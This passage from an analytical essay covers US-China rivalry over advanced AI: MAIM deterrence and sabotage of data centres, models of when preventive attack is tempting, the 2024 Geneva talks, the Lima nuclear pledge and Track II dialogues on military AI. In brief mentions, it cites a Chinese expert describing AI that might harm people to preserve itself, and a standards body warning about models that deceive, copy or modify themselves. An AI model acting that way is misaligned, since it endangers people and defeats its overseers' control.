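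Chinese planners may not draw these distinctions. The original Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb, which the United States used three weeks after first testing it. Planners in Beijing who read that Congress's advisers want another such project have good reason to ask what the United States would do with the result.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the commission's plan would backfire because China would not let the United States build something that could end China's independence. (Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang now runs AI at Meta.) They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. A rival might corrupt a training run with a cyberattack, for example, and if that failed, bomb the data centre or its power supply. If every state knows that the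 others can and will sabotage such an attempt, none has much to gain by making one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAD, striking first is pointless because a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker, whereas under MAIM the threatened country strikes first, before the superintelligence exists. Mazarr objects that this reverses the source of Cold War stability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and China both have them.

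MAIM can keep the peace only if each state can see what its rivals are building and knows which activities would provoke an attack. Sabotage must also be feasible without setting off a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think large AI projects are easy to find, because their data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to be buried easily. Most AI companies also have weak security, so a capable foreign intelligence service can learn what they are doing. However, finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on this would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, and fears that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose inspecting data centres and checking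 where chips are, and expect the fear of sabotage to persuade governments to accept both.

They also propose recursion as a red line. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help, they say, other states would be justified in disrupting it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with MAD, where the red line was a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that a country could approach recursion in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI agents already do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies.

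Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas an AI company could reach recursion through a series of ordinary improvements to its own tools. Its government might therefore cross China's red line without deciding to or even noticing.

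The two sides of the debate over feasibility have different attacks in mind. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja focus more on cyberattacks and cutting off supplies of specialised hardware. The disagreement may matter less than how well companies defend themselves. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see some promise in deterrence because it would slow both countries down. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only option left and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Delaney draws the odd conclusion that people who favour MAIM should want AI companies to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity and build their data centres far from cities. Weaker cybersecurity would also make the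 companies' models easier for criminals to steal.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country risking a wider war by attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with mild sabotage and increase it gradually, so that the two sides have time to negotiate. This assumes that the victim recognises mild sabotage as a warning. A company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and the attacker would then have to use more severe sabotage to get the warning across.

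RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would stop a state from racing. They argue that a state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still do some good, because the racing state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the more modest claim that MAIM would slow a race down.

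Delaney tries to quantify the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 15% if each were ten percentage points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher.

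Mazarr would rather have the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI. He also wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar case for resilience. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate has confirmed its "belligerent intentions". If the United States followed Mazarr's advice and China reasoned like Hendrycks and Khoja, China could mistake a precaution against war for the start of a bid for dominance. The two governments would need to agree on how to interpret hardening before either did much of it.

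### When an attack becomes tempting

Suppose a leader thinks the rival has a chance q of gaining a decisive lead, which would do harm L to the leader's country. The leader also thinks an attack would prevent that lead, but that retaliation and lost trade would do harm C. Attacking is tempting when q × L is greater than C.

Let L be 100 and C be 20. A leader who puts q at 0.3 expects to lose 30 by waiting, which is more than the cost of attacking. A leader who puts it at 0.1 expects to lose only 10 and has no reason to attack. The turning point is 0.2, and it moves when the other numbers change:

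| Situation | Attack is tempting when q is above |
|---|---|
| L = 100, C = 20 | 20% |
| The attack works only half the time | 40% |
| Resilience halves the loss, to 50 | 40% |
| A cyberattack that nobody can trace cuts the cost to 5 | 5% |
| Likely nuclear retaliation raises the cost to 90 | 90% |

Mazarr's proposals would raise the turning point by reducing the loss and making attacks less likely to work. MAIM lowers it, because the threat is believable only if attacking has little enough downside for the attacker. A leader would then need less evidence to attack and would be more likely to do so by mistake.

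Information about the rival's progress matters most near the turning point, but it calms a leader only if the leader's fears were exaggerated. If the true chance is 0.1 and the rival's secrecy has led a leader to guess 0.3, an inspection could prevent a war. It could start one if the true chance is 0.3 and the leader had guessed 0.1.

Teaching leaders about AI raises the same problem. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that would make preventive war more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the paper that an AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, and describes this as a trap for anyone who advises governments. A well-briefed leader might have reason to bomb a data centre, while one who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction has none. Rendall and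 colleagues think such complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war, though it also leads governments to neglect the danger of AI that nobody controls.

This complicates the claim that leaders' ignorance hampers de-escalation. Leaders who learn how powerful AI may become raise their estimate of L, and perhaps of q, so an official briefing that covered only the technology could leave both countries less safe. If they also learn how the rival sees things, they realise that their own secrecy and boasts are increasing the rival's estimate of q.

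Beijing might also attack the supply of chips instead of the data centres. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, warns that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, they might take action against the island that they would not otherwise have considered. American export controls may have made this option less harmful to China, since it can't legally buy the chips whose production would stop.

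### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, they argue, a race makes war between the great powers more likely, increases the risk of losing control of the AI, and undermines liberal democracy. They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", which is the Stag Hunt again, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

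Their conclusion depends heavily on what would happen to the winner. Suppose that being left behind is worth −100, as before, that a race between both countries is nearly as bad, at −90, and that racing alone is still worth 3. A state then needs to be 91% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, which is not much easier than reaching 99%. Now suppose that a country racing alone also has a 50% chance of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth −100. Racing alone is then worth −48.5 on average, and the state needs to be only 16% sure of its rival's restraint. Leaders who think they could control a superintelligence will therefore find the argument weak, while those who doubt it have a strong reason to stop even if they trust the other side very little.

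Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and his co-authors, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who supports racing, argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, then bring other countries into a safety agreement on its own terms. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. Other countries may also reject American terms, as the Soviet Union did after the United States offered in 1946, under the Baruch Plan, to hand atomic energy over to an international body. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance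 Research*, a review of 43 studies, cites Boudreaux's finding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux also argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) examines the domestic effects of talk of an AI race. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it did not become law. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI had made a similar appeal that March, telling the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

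According to Abiri, this belief requires that a lead will last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that a country is safer without them. Abiri rejects all three claims. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a small difference in test scores does not show how long it takes to close, and people who expect AI to improve itself recursively think that even a short lead could become decisive. On the second, China has regulated its chatbots since 2023, yet its best models are only months behind, so rules on AI cannot be an enormous handicap. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related argument that AI companies use a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk than the public has agreed to.

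Abiri also says that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If so, they might oppose regulation just as firmly without a Chinese rival, and easing the rivalry would not by itself bring the rules back. Dropping the rules still affects the rivalry, because officials in Beijing can see an American government removing safeguards to move faster and have to decide how to respond.

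### Whether China is in the same race

Much of the evidence suggests that the Chinese government has priorities other than superintelligence. Kulacki reports that at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025, an expert from a leading Chinese university said that some people in China were interested in AGI, but that it was not driving Party policy. The expert said that hundreds of small and medium-sized companies were competing to sell immediately useful products, and that the industry was more interested in "embodied" AI such as robots. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one academic speaking to foreigners, but Mazarr also finds that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Beijing's target of AI in more than 70% of key sectors by 2027 also fits this description.

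American critics of China, who have no reason to make it look harmless, give a similar account. In August 2026 the commission that had called for a Manhattan Project reported that China was collecting data from its factories, transport, banks and hospitals to train AI for industry, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. The commission thought this might give China an advantage in commercial and military robots. Its vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that Beijing was deliberately spreading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make the world more dependent on China. A country trying to win alone with a secret superintelligence would probably not give its best models away.

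These are still forms of competition, and some analysts think they are the ones that matter. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, and says that Washington is training for a sprint. If that is right, China could win without trying to build a superintelligence.

China also shows signs of interest in the most advanced AI. The expert in Tokyo acknowledged that large Chinese companies were pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is the company's goal, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba set out a plan to reach "artificial superintelligence". Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in July 2026. In its draft export controls that October, the Chinese government singled out models ranked among the world's ten best, so it evidently thinks the most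 capable models are worth protecting.

China's emphasis on adoption may reflect a shortage of chips rather than an unwillingness to race, since a country with too few chips to train the largest models will concentrate on using smaller ones well. NIPP, an American think tank, argues that Beijing knows it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it catches up. On this view, Chinese support for international rules on AI is a tactic. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a split among analysts. Some are sure that China means to beat the United States at the frontier, while others expect it to wait for American breakthroughs and copy them.

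How governments handled Nvidia's H200 chips is a better test than official statements of whether they believe they are racing to superintelligence. When Washington allowed sales to China, Beijing discouraged purchases. A government that thought the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world should have bought every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about building its own chip industry, which makes sense in a contest that will last decades but not in one that will end in a few years. Rendall and colleagues apply the same test to the United States and argue that a government set on winning such a race would not have offered the chips for sale.

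The 2026 evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are racing towards superintelligence but that their government is not, at least not yet. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is, and Triolo calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. American advisers have few chances to check whether China is racing. When Kuiken led the commission's first visit to China in seven years, in July 2026, he complained that many of the meetings it wanted never took place. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, explained that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policy and saw little to gain from letting technology executives speak frankly to it.

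## The 2024 Geneva talks and the pledge on nuclear weapons

In Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the dangers of AI. They met for one day and agreed on very little. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi had arranged the talks when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they wanted government talks to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. China's statement was vaguer. It listed AI alongside counter-narcotics and other subjects on which the two governments should cooperate, according to *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). Xi also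 pressed Biden at the summit to lift export controls.

A month earlier, Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China proposed testing AI systems according to their risk, sharing the benefits with every country, and discussing a United Nations body to govern AI. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, add that China wanted respect for differences between countries' policies. China also objected to countries disrupting the AI supply chain with unilateral coercive measures, an obvious reference to the American chip controls. American officials therefore had seven months' warning before the Geneva talks that Beijing saw the controls as part of AI governance.

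They knew less about who would represent China. Sheehan warned after Woodside that Chinese ministries were promoting different approaches to AI. The Cyberspace Administration had taken the lead in writing China's domestic rules and the October initiative, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. Neither led the delegation to Geneva.

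### Who went and what they raised

The two delegations met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. They talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their team included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes and enforces the chip controls.

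Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to a ministry statement translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The delegation included officials from the Cyberspace Administration, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and three government bodies concerned with science, industry and planning. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, so the people who would use military AI were probably absent.

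| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | Officials for technology and security | The Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs |
| Topics announced beforehand | Risk and safety, mainly of advanced systems | Technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" |
| Where rules should come from | A global consensus, with no forum named | The United Nations as the main channel |
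| Complaint about the other side | China's misuse of AI | American restrictions on China's AI |

Before the talks, the two sides described their purpose differently. A White House official told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety and were not meant to produce major deals, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The Chinese agenda, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), had a third item broad enough to include export controls.

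After the Geneva talks, both governments called the discussion constructive, but each also publicly complained about the other. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, 2024). The Chinese said they had made clear their "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" (CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024).

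The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives a less polite account, based on four people who attended. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese delegates wanted Washington to reverse its limits on technology transfers and suggested joint research projects instead. American officials were unlikely to accept joint research because they were trying to keep the largest possible lead in AI.

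Jake Sullivan has since defended the meeting in his Asialink essay. He concedes that it had no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

### Why no second round followed

The two governments prepared for another meeting. Sullivan held 14 hours of talks in Beijing in August 2024, and told reporters that the talks had covered "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). But at the same press conference he promised to keep restricting advanced technology. American officials were then negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments over new limits on China's chipmaking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024). A week after the Geneva talks, an RSIS analysis (2024) had already named export controls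 as a likely obstacle to further talks.

The choice of delegates made it harder to keep the two subjects apart. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Geopolitechs inferred from the list of Chinese delegates that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relations with the United States, and AI safety as secondary. A diplomat responsible for the whole relationship has much more reason to raise its worst dispute than to discuss how to test a model.

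In principle, Washington could have eased the chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety, an exchange that Singer calls "chips for safety". He says the idea was rejected in 2024 and deserved to be rejected again in 2026. Washington would have had to ease the controls first, without being able to check most of China's promises about software, while Beijing could count the chips as they arrived. Even officials who fully understood China's fears might have refused such a deal.

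The Biden administration also ran out of time, as Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. Sullivan told The Times that he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that it did not seem particularly interested. Xiao noted in September 2026 that the two countries had held no other official AI dialogue for more than two years after Geneva.

### What each side seems to have misjudged

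The American delegates seem to have assumed that extreme risks were a shared concern that the two sides could discuss despite their disagreements over trade policy. But the Chinese delegates were hearing about the dangers of advanced AI from the government that was denying China the chips to build it. Sullivan now says the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He describes the suspicion accurately but attributes it to a general Chinese attitude, whereas the Chinese delegates had objected to a particular American policy. What Booth and Wheeler call security dilemma sensibility would include asking how far that policy had caused the suspicion.

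The Chinese delegates seem to have made two mistakes of their own. They treated the chip controls as something a meeting on AI safety could change, although Sullivan had presented them in 2022 as a lasting shift in strategy. They also seem to have taken American alarm about runaway AI as a debating point, when many people in the room sincerely believed the danger was real. By dismissing the danger, they gave the Americans reason to think Beijing was either reckless or pretending.

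Some Americans concluded that Beijing was pretending. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in artificial general intelligence, or as ignorant of its risks, as its officials have suggested. He told The Times that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen a different path. The newspaper also reports a worry that Beijing will plead weakness to win concessions, as many in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said people in the American AI community find China's account so hard to believe that they wonder whether it has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

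The Chinese could dismiss American warnings of danger as an attempt to hold China back, and the Americans could suspect that the Chinese were playing down the danger to hide a programme or get a better deal. Neither suspicion is absurd, since a government that wanted to keep its lead would find safety talks useful, and one that was behind would gain from slowing its rival. But a delegate who starts with such a theory can learn almost nothing from seven hours of talks, because anything the other side says will seem to fit it.

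Most detailed accounts of the talks are American, and the American participants had some reason to blame China for the lack of results. Sullivan, however, believes that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely accepted the need for cooperation and authorised it, but felt much less urgency than Washington did. If he is right, the two governments disagreed more about how soon the danger would arrive than about whether it existed.

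### Concerns that both countries had already stated

Some people in China had warned publicly about runaway AI before the Geneva talks. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials and prominent experts in both countries. To find Chinese statements, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then added other terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment".

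People in both countries had expressed similar fears about AI. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, a well-known Chinese network security specialist, described AI systems that might harm people to preserve themselves. In the United States, the heads of AI companies and leading researchers had told the Senate about loss of control, and four senators had proposed a framework for dealing with AI that could help someone build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Both governments had also signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which named misuse and loss of control as risks of the most advanced AI.

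The most telling Chinese example comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards. In early 2024, it told companies offering generative AI to pay close attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. This is roughly the danger that Chinese delegates reportedly dismissed as academic a few months later. The delegation more likely knew about this guidance but had come to discuss other issues, since the Cyberspace Administration, which guides the committee's work, had representatives at the talks. It is also possible that the delegates did not know what the committee had written.

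But the two countries' approaches to AI safety also differed. The same committee worried at length about AI that produces politically forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, which no American official would count as a safety problem. China had also not joined the network of AI safety institutes that the United States and Britain were setting up with other countries.

Wasil and Durgin's method limits what the comparison can prove. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to measure how common such views were, so they would have found some overlap even if most officials in both countries thought the idea silly. Many of the Chinese quotations come from academics, whose influence on policy is hard to judge. The comparison does establish that an American negotiator in May 2024 could have opened with a Chinese government standard, which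 would have been harder to dismiss as a trap than an American theory.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which leaves each government to decide what is prudent.

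Sullivan writes that the pledge took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to differ publicly with its partner. China had also declined to endorse a statement on military AI at a conference in Seoul that September. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

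The United States gave up much less than China did. It had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, as Camp and Bachman point out, and American officials had been publicly urging China and Russia to do the same. China had not made such a statement before, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

### What the pledge does not cover

The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. AI could do every step before that without breaking it. When a satellite's sensors detect heat, one program classifies whether it comes from a missile. Another estimates how many missiles there are and where they will land. A third might list the possible responses and the targets for each, after which a president has a few minutes to choose.

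A person who makes the final decision can still make the wrong one because of a software error. Suppose a warning program detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, about 99% of the alarms will be false. But if a leader believes during a crisis that the chance has risen to one in 1,000, the same alarm will seem 91% likely to be real. A leader who mistakes a frightened rival for an aggressor could therefore believe a false alarm and order a launch, even though humans kept full control of the decision.

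Biden and Xi also left out conventional weapons. Nothing they agreed in Lima forbids an AI-guided drone strike or cyberattack that damages a nuclear command post, though such an attack might convince the targeted country that a nuclear strike was coming. Nor did they define "control", which could mean anything from a long deliberation to a single officer approving a computer-generated recommendation.

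The two governments' statements also provided no means of verification. To confirm that a human makes the decision, a foreign inspector would have to study the launch procedures and the software behind them, which are among the most closely guarded secrets of any nuclear power. China-US Focus had warned in June 2024 that parallel statements by the two governments would have this problem.

### What the pledge was worth

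The pledge was almost no evidence of peaceful intentions. A greedy state planning a war of conquest also wants to decide for itself when to use its nuclear weapons, so it would make the pledge about as readily as a security seeker would. Suppose 95% of security seekers and 90% of greedy states would make it. An observer who was 70% confident that a rival was a security seeker would become 71% confident after the pledge. Sullivan admitted in Lima that nobody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI.

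Sullivan also valued the pledge because, he told reporters, he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields. In July 2024, China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Sullivan was careful to call the pledge "nuclear risk reduction", meaning steps to avoid mistakes, rather than arms control, which limits the weapons themselves. About a year and a half later, he described it to The Times as "a breaking of the seal".

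Analysts in the United States mostly agreed that the pledge mattered, but made only modest claims for it. Camp and Bachman, of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, call it a significant breakthrough after modest results and take it as a sign that China may accept some limits on military AI. A writer for Australia's Lowy Institute thought it the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated points from Woodside.

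Chinese officials said much less. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, China's official summary of the meeting repeated the point about nuclear weapons, but the foreign ministry did not immediately respond to questions about it. In Lima, Xi put more public emphasis on four "red lines", including Taiwan, and complained again about the chip controls. It is hard to tell from this whether Beijing saw the pledge as a first step or as a small courtesy to a departing president.

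The pledge did nothing to slow the rest of the competition. The next month, the two governments imposed new trade restrictions on each other, covering memory chips and metals. The pledge was still useful because it named one application of AI that both governments reject. Each can cite the other leader's promise if that leader's government is ever found automating a nuclear launch. The pledge also gave later negotiators wording to build on, and in 2026 Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. Before their May summit that year, people in the AI industry were advising the White House to seek additional narrow deals like the pledge rather than one sweeping agreement.

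## Unofficial dialogues and proposed rules for military AI

In April 2024, seven months before the Lima pledge, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that a group of American and Chinese experts had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The group was a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. (In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join them in a private capacity.) These talks are easier to hold than official ones because participants can try out ideas without committing anyone to them, but governments can ignore the results.

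### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run the dialogue since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for it.

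In January 2025, several participants described the dialogue publicly in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, led the American team. Chris Meserole, who wrote the 2018 essay on AI and the security dilemma, helped start the talks. The Chinese participants included Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua center, and Lu Chuanying, who studies cybersecurity. Xiao said they could also draw on more than 20 other Chinese specialists. The teams met in third countries and published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak more freely.

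Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the teams' most useful work. If each side believes the other does not understand AI's faults, it will expect the other to field unsafe systems and will be tempted to neglect safety itself. The memos gave participants an answer to people who argued that the other side did not understand these faults. America's National Security Commission on AI later made a similar assumption about China. But the memos showed only what Chinese scholars understood, and PLA officers working to a deadline may act differently.

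The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios in which an accident could have been either country's fault, and sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she learned something about each side's fears from how their proposals differed. Unlike most published war games, these included Chinese players, but the organisers have described the games only in general terms.

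The teams' main publication is a glossary. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". China Daily calls it a shared glossary, but Brookings describes two parallel glossaries, each written by one country's experts. The teams compared their governments' definitions instead of looking for wording that both could accept.

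Differences in definitions can change what a promise means. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations, China defined lethal autonomous weapons as, among other things, impossible to switch off once started. A ban on such weapons would cover almost no real drones. An American who didn't know this definition might be reassured by China's support for a ban and later feel cheated.

### Which dangers to deal with first

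In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange that members of both teams published in November 2025, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes a way to decide which dangers the two governments should tackle first. She divides a crisis into four phases. Suppose glare on the sea causes a patrol drone to mistake a coastguard cutter for a missile boat (initiation). The drone fires (action), sailors die (effect), and the other navy sends its own drones to the area (response), where they might make mistakes too.

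Sisson lists seven kinds of trigger. Three are technical failures: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, one that they can't, and a natural disturbance that distorts a signal. The other four are uses of AI that disrupt or destroy something, whether or not a government intended this.

She gives three possible methods for ranking these triggers, but no ranking of her own. Governments could multiply each trigger's probability by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which it might cause a crisis, or start with the technology closest to deployment. The first is the usual way to measure risk, but she points out that nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Some invented numbers show how much this matters:

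| Trigger | Chance in a year | Seriousness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patrol drone misidentifies a boat (identifiable error) | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| A cyber tool disables a rival's satellite without authorisation (accidental disruption) | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| A warning system mistakes a natural signal for missiles (signal distortion) | 0.1% | 4,000 | 4 |

The false missile warning ranks first, but if its true probability is 0.01%, its risk falls to 0.4 and it ranks last. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of something so rare. Ranking by closeness to deployment avoids this problem and would probably put the patrol drone first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua objects in his reply that a technology that seems immature may suddenly come into use. He would start with what is nearly ready and keep watching the rest.

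In another reply, Xiao (2025) praises Sisson's work but argues that the two countries first have to escape the security dilemma. The two papers differ on several points:

| | Sisson | Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| **Main obstacle** | No agreed method for deciding what to govern first | Mutual distrust, which each side's precautions make worse |
| **Main uncertainty** | How often AI will fail, and how badly | What the other side intends |
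| **First step** | Agree on a ranking method, even an imperfect one | Stop treating the competition as a fight for survival, and use technical talks such as Sisson's to begin |
| **Next step** | Govern whatever ranks highest | Name the areas too sensitive for cooperation, and stop adding to them |
| **Wider work** | Protect civilians if a crisis happens anyway | Cooperate on AI safety and help developing countries through the UN |

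Xiao finds all four elements of Herz's theory in the competition over AI. No binding treaty governs the technology, the two governments suspect each other, states are putting security ahead of cooperation, and surveys show that people in many countries feel less safe. The evidence for the last two is weak because Xiao cites the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, which would make people feel unsafe even without competition over AI.

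Xiao also treats the lack of an agreed ranking method as a sign of the security dilemma, but close allies would find it just as hard to predict how often a drone will fail. Uncertainty about failure rates and uncertainty about a rival's intentions do make each other worse. A government that doesn't know how often a rival's drones malfunction can't tell whether a particular shot was an accident, and if it distrusts the rival, it will probably assume the shot was deliberate.

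The exchange also suggests that security dilemma sensibility can be limited even among people who have spent years talking to each other. Neither author describes how their own country's military AI looks to the other country. Xiao describes American controls in detail and explains why they look like containment to Beijing, but the only American fear Xiao mentions is losing global leadership, not facing Chinese drones in a war over Taiwan. Sisson treats the two countries as interchangeable and never discusses why either might be afraid.

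### Rules for encounters between machines

Xiao believes that rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward. Confidence-building measures ask for less, because they depend on both sides wanting to avoid a war by accident. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe 13 of them in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), and Kahl suggests others in his reply to Sisson. Some of the main ones are:

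| Measure | Misreading it could prevent | What a state would reveal | How a state could abuse it |
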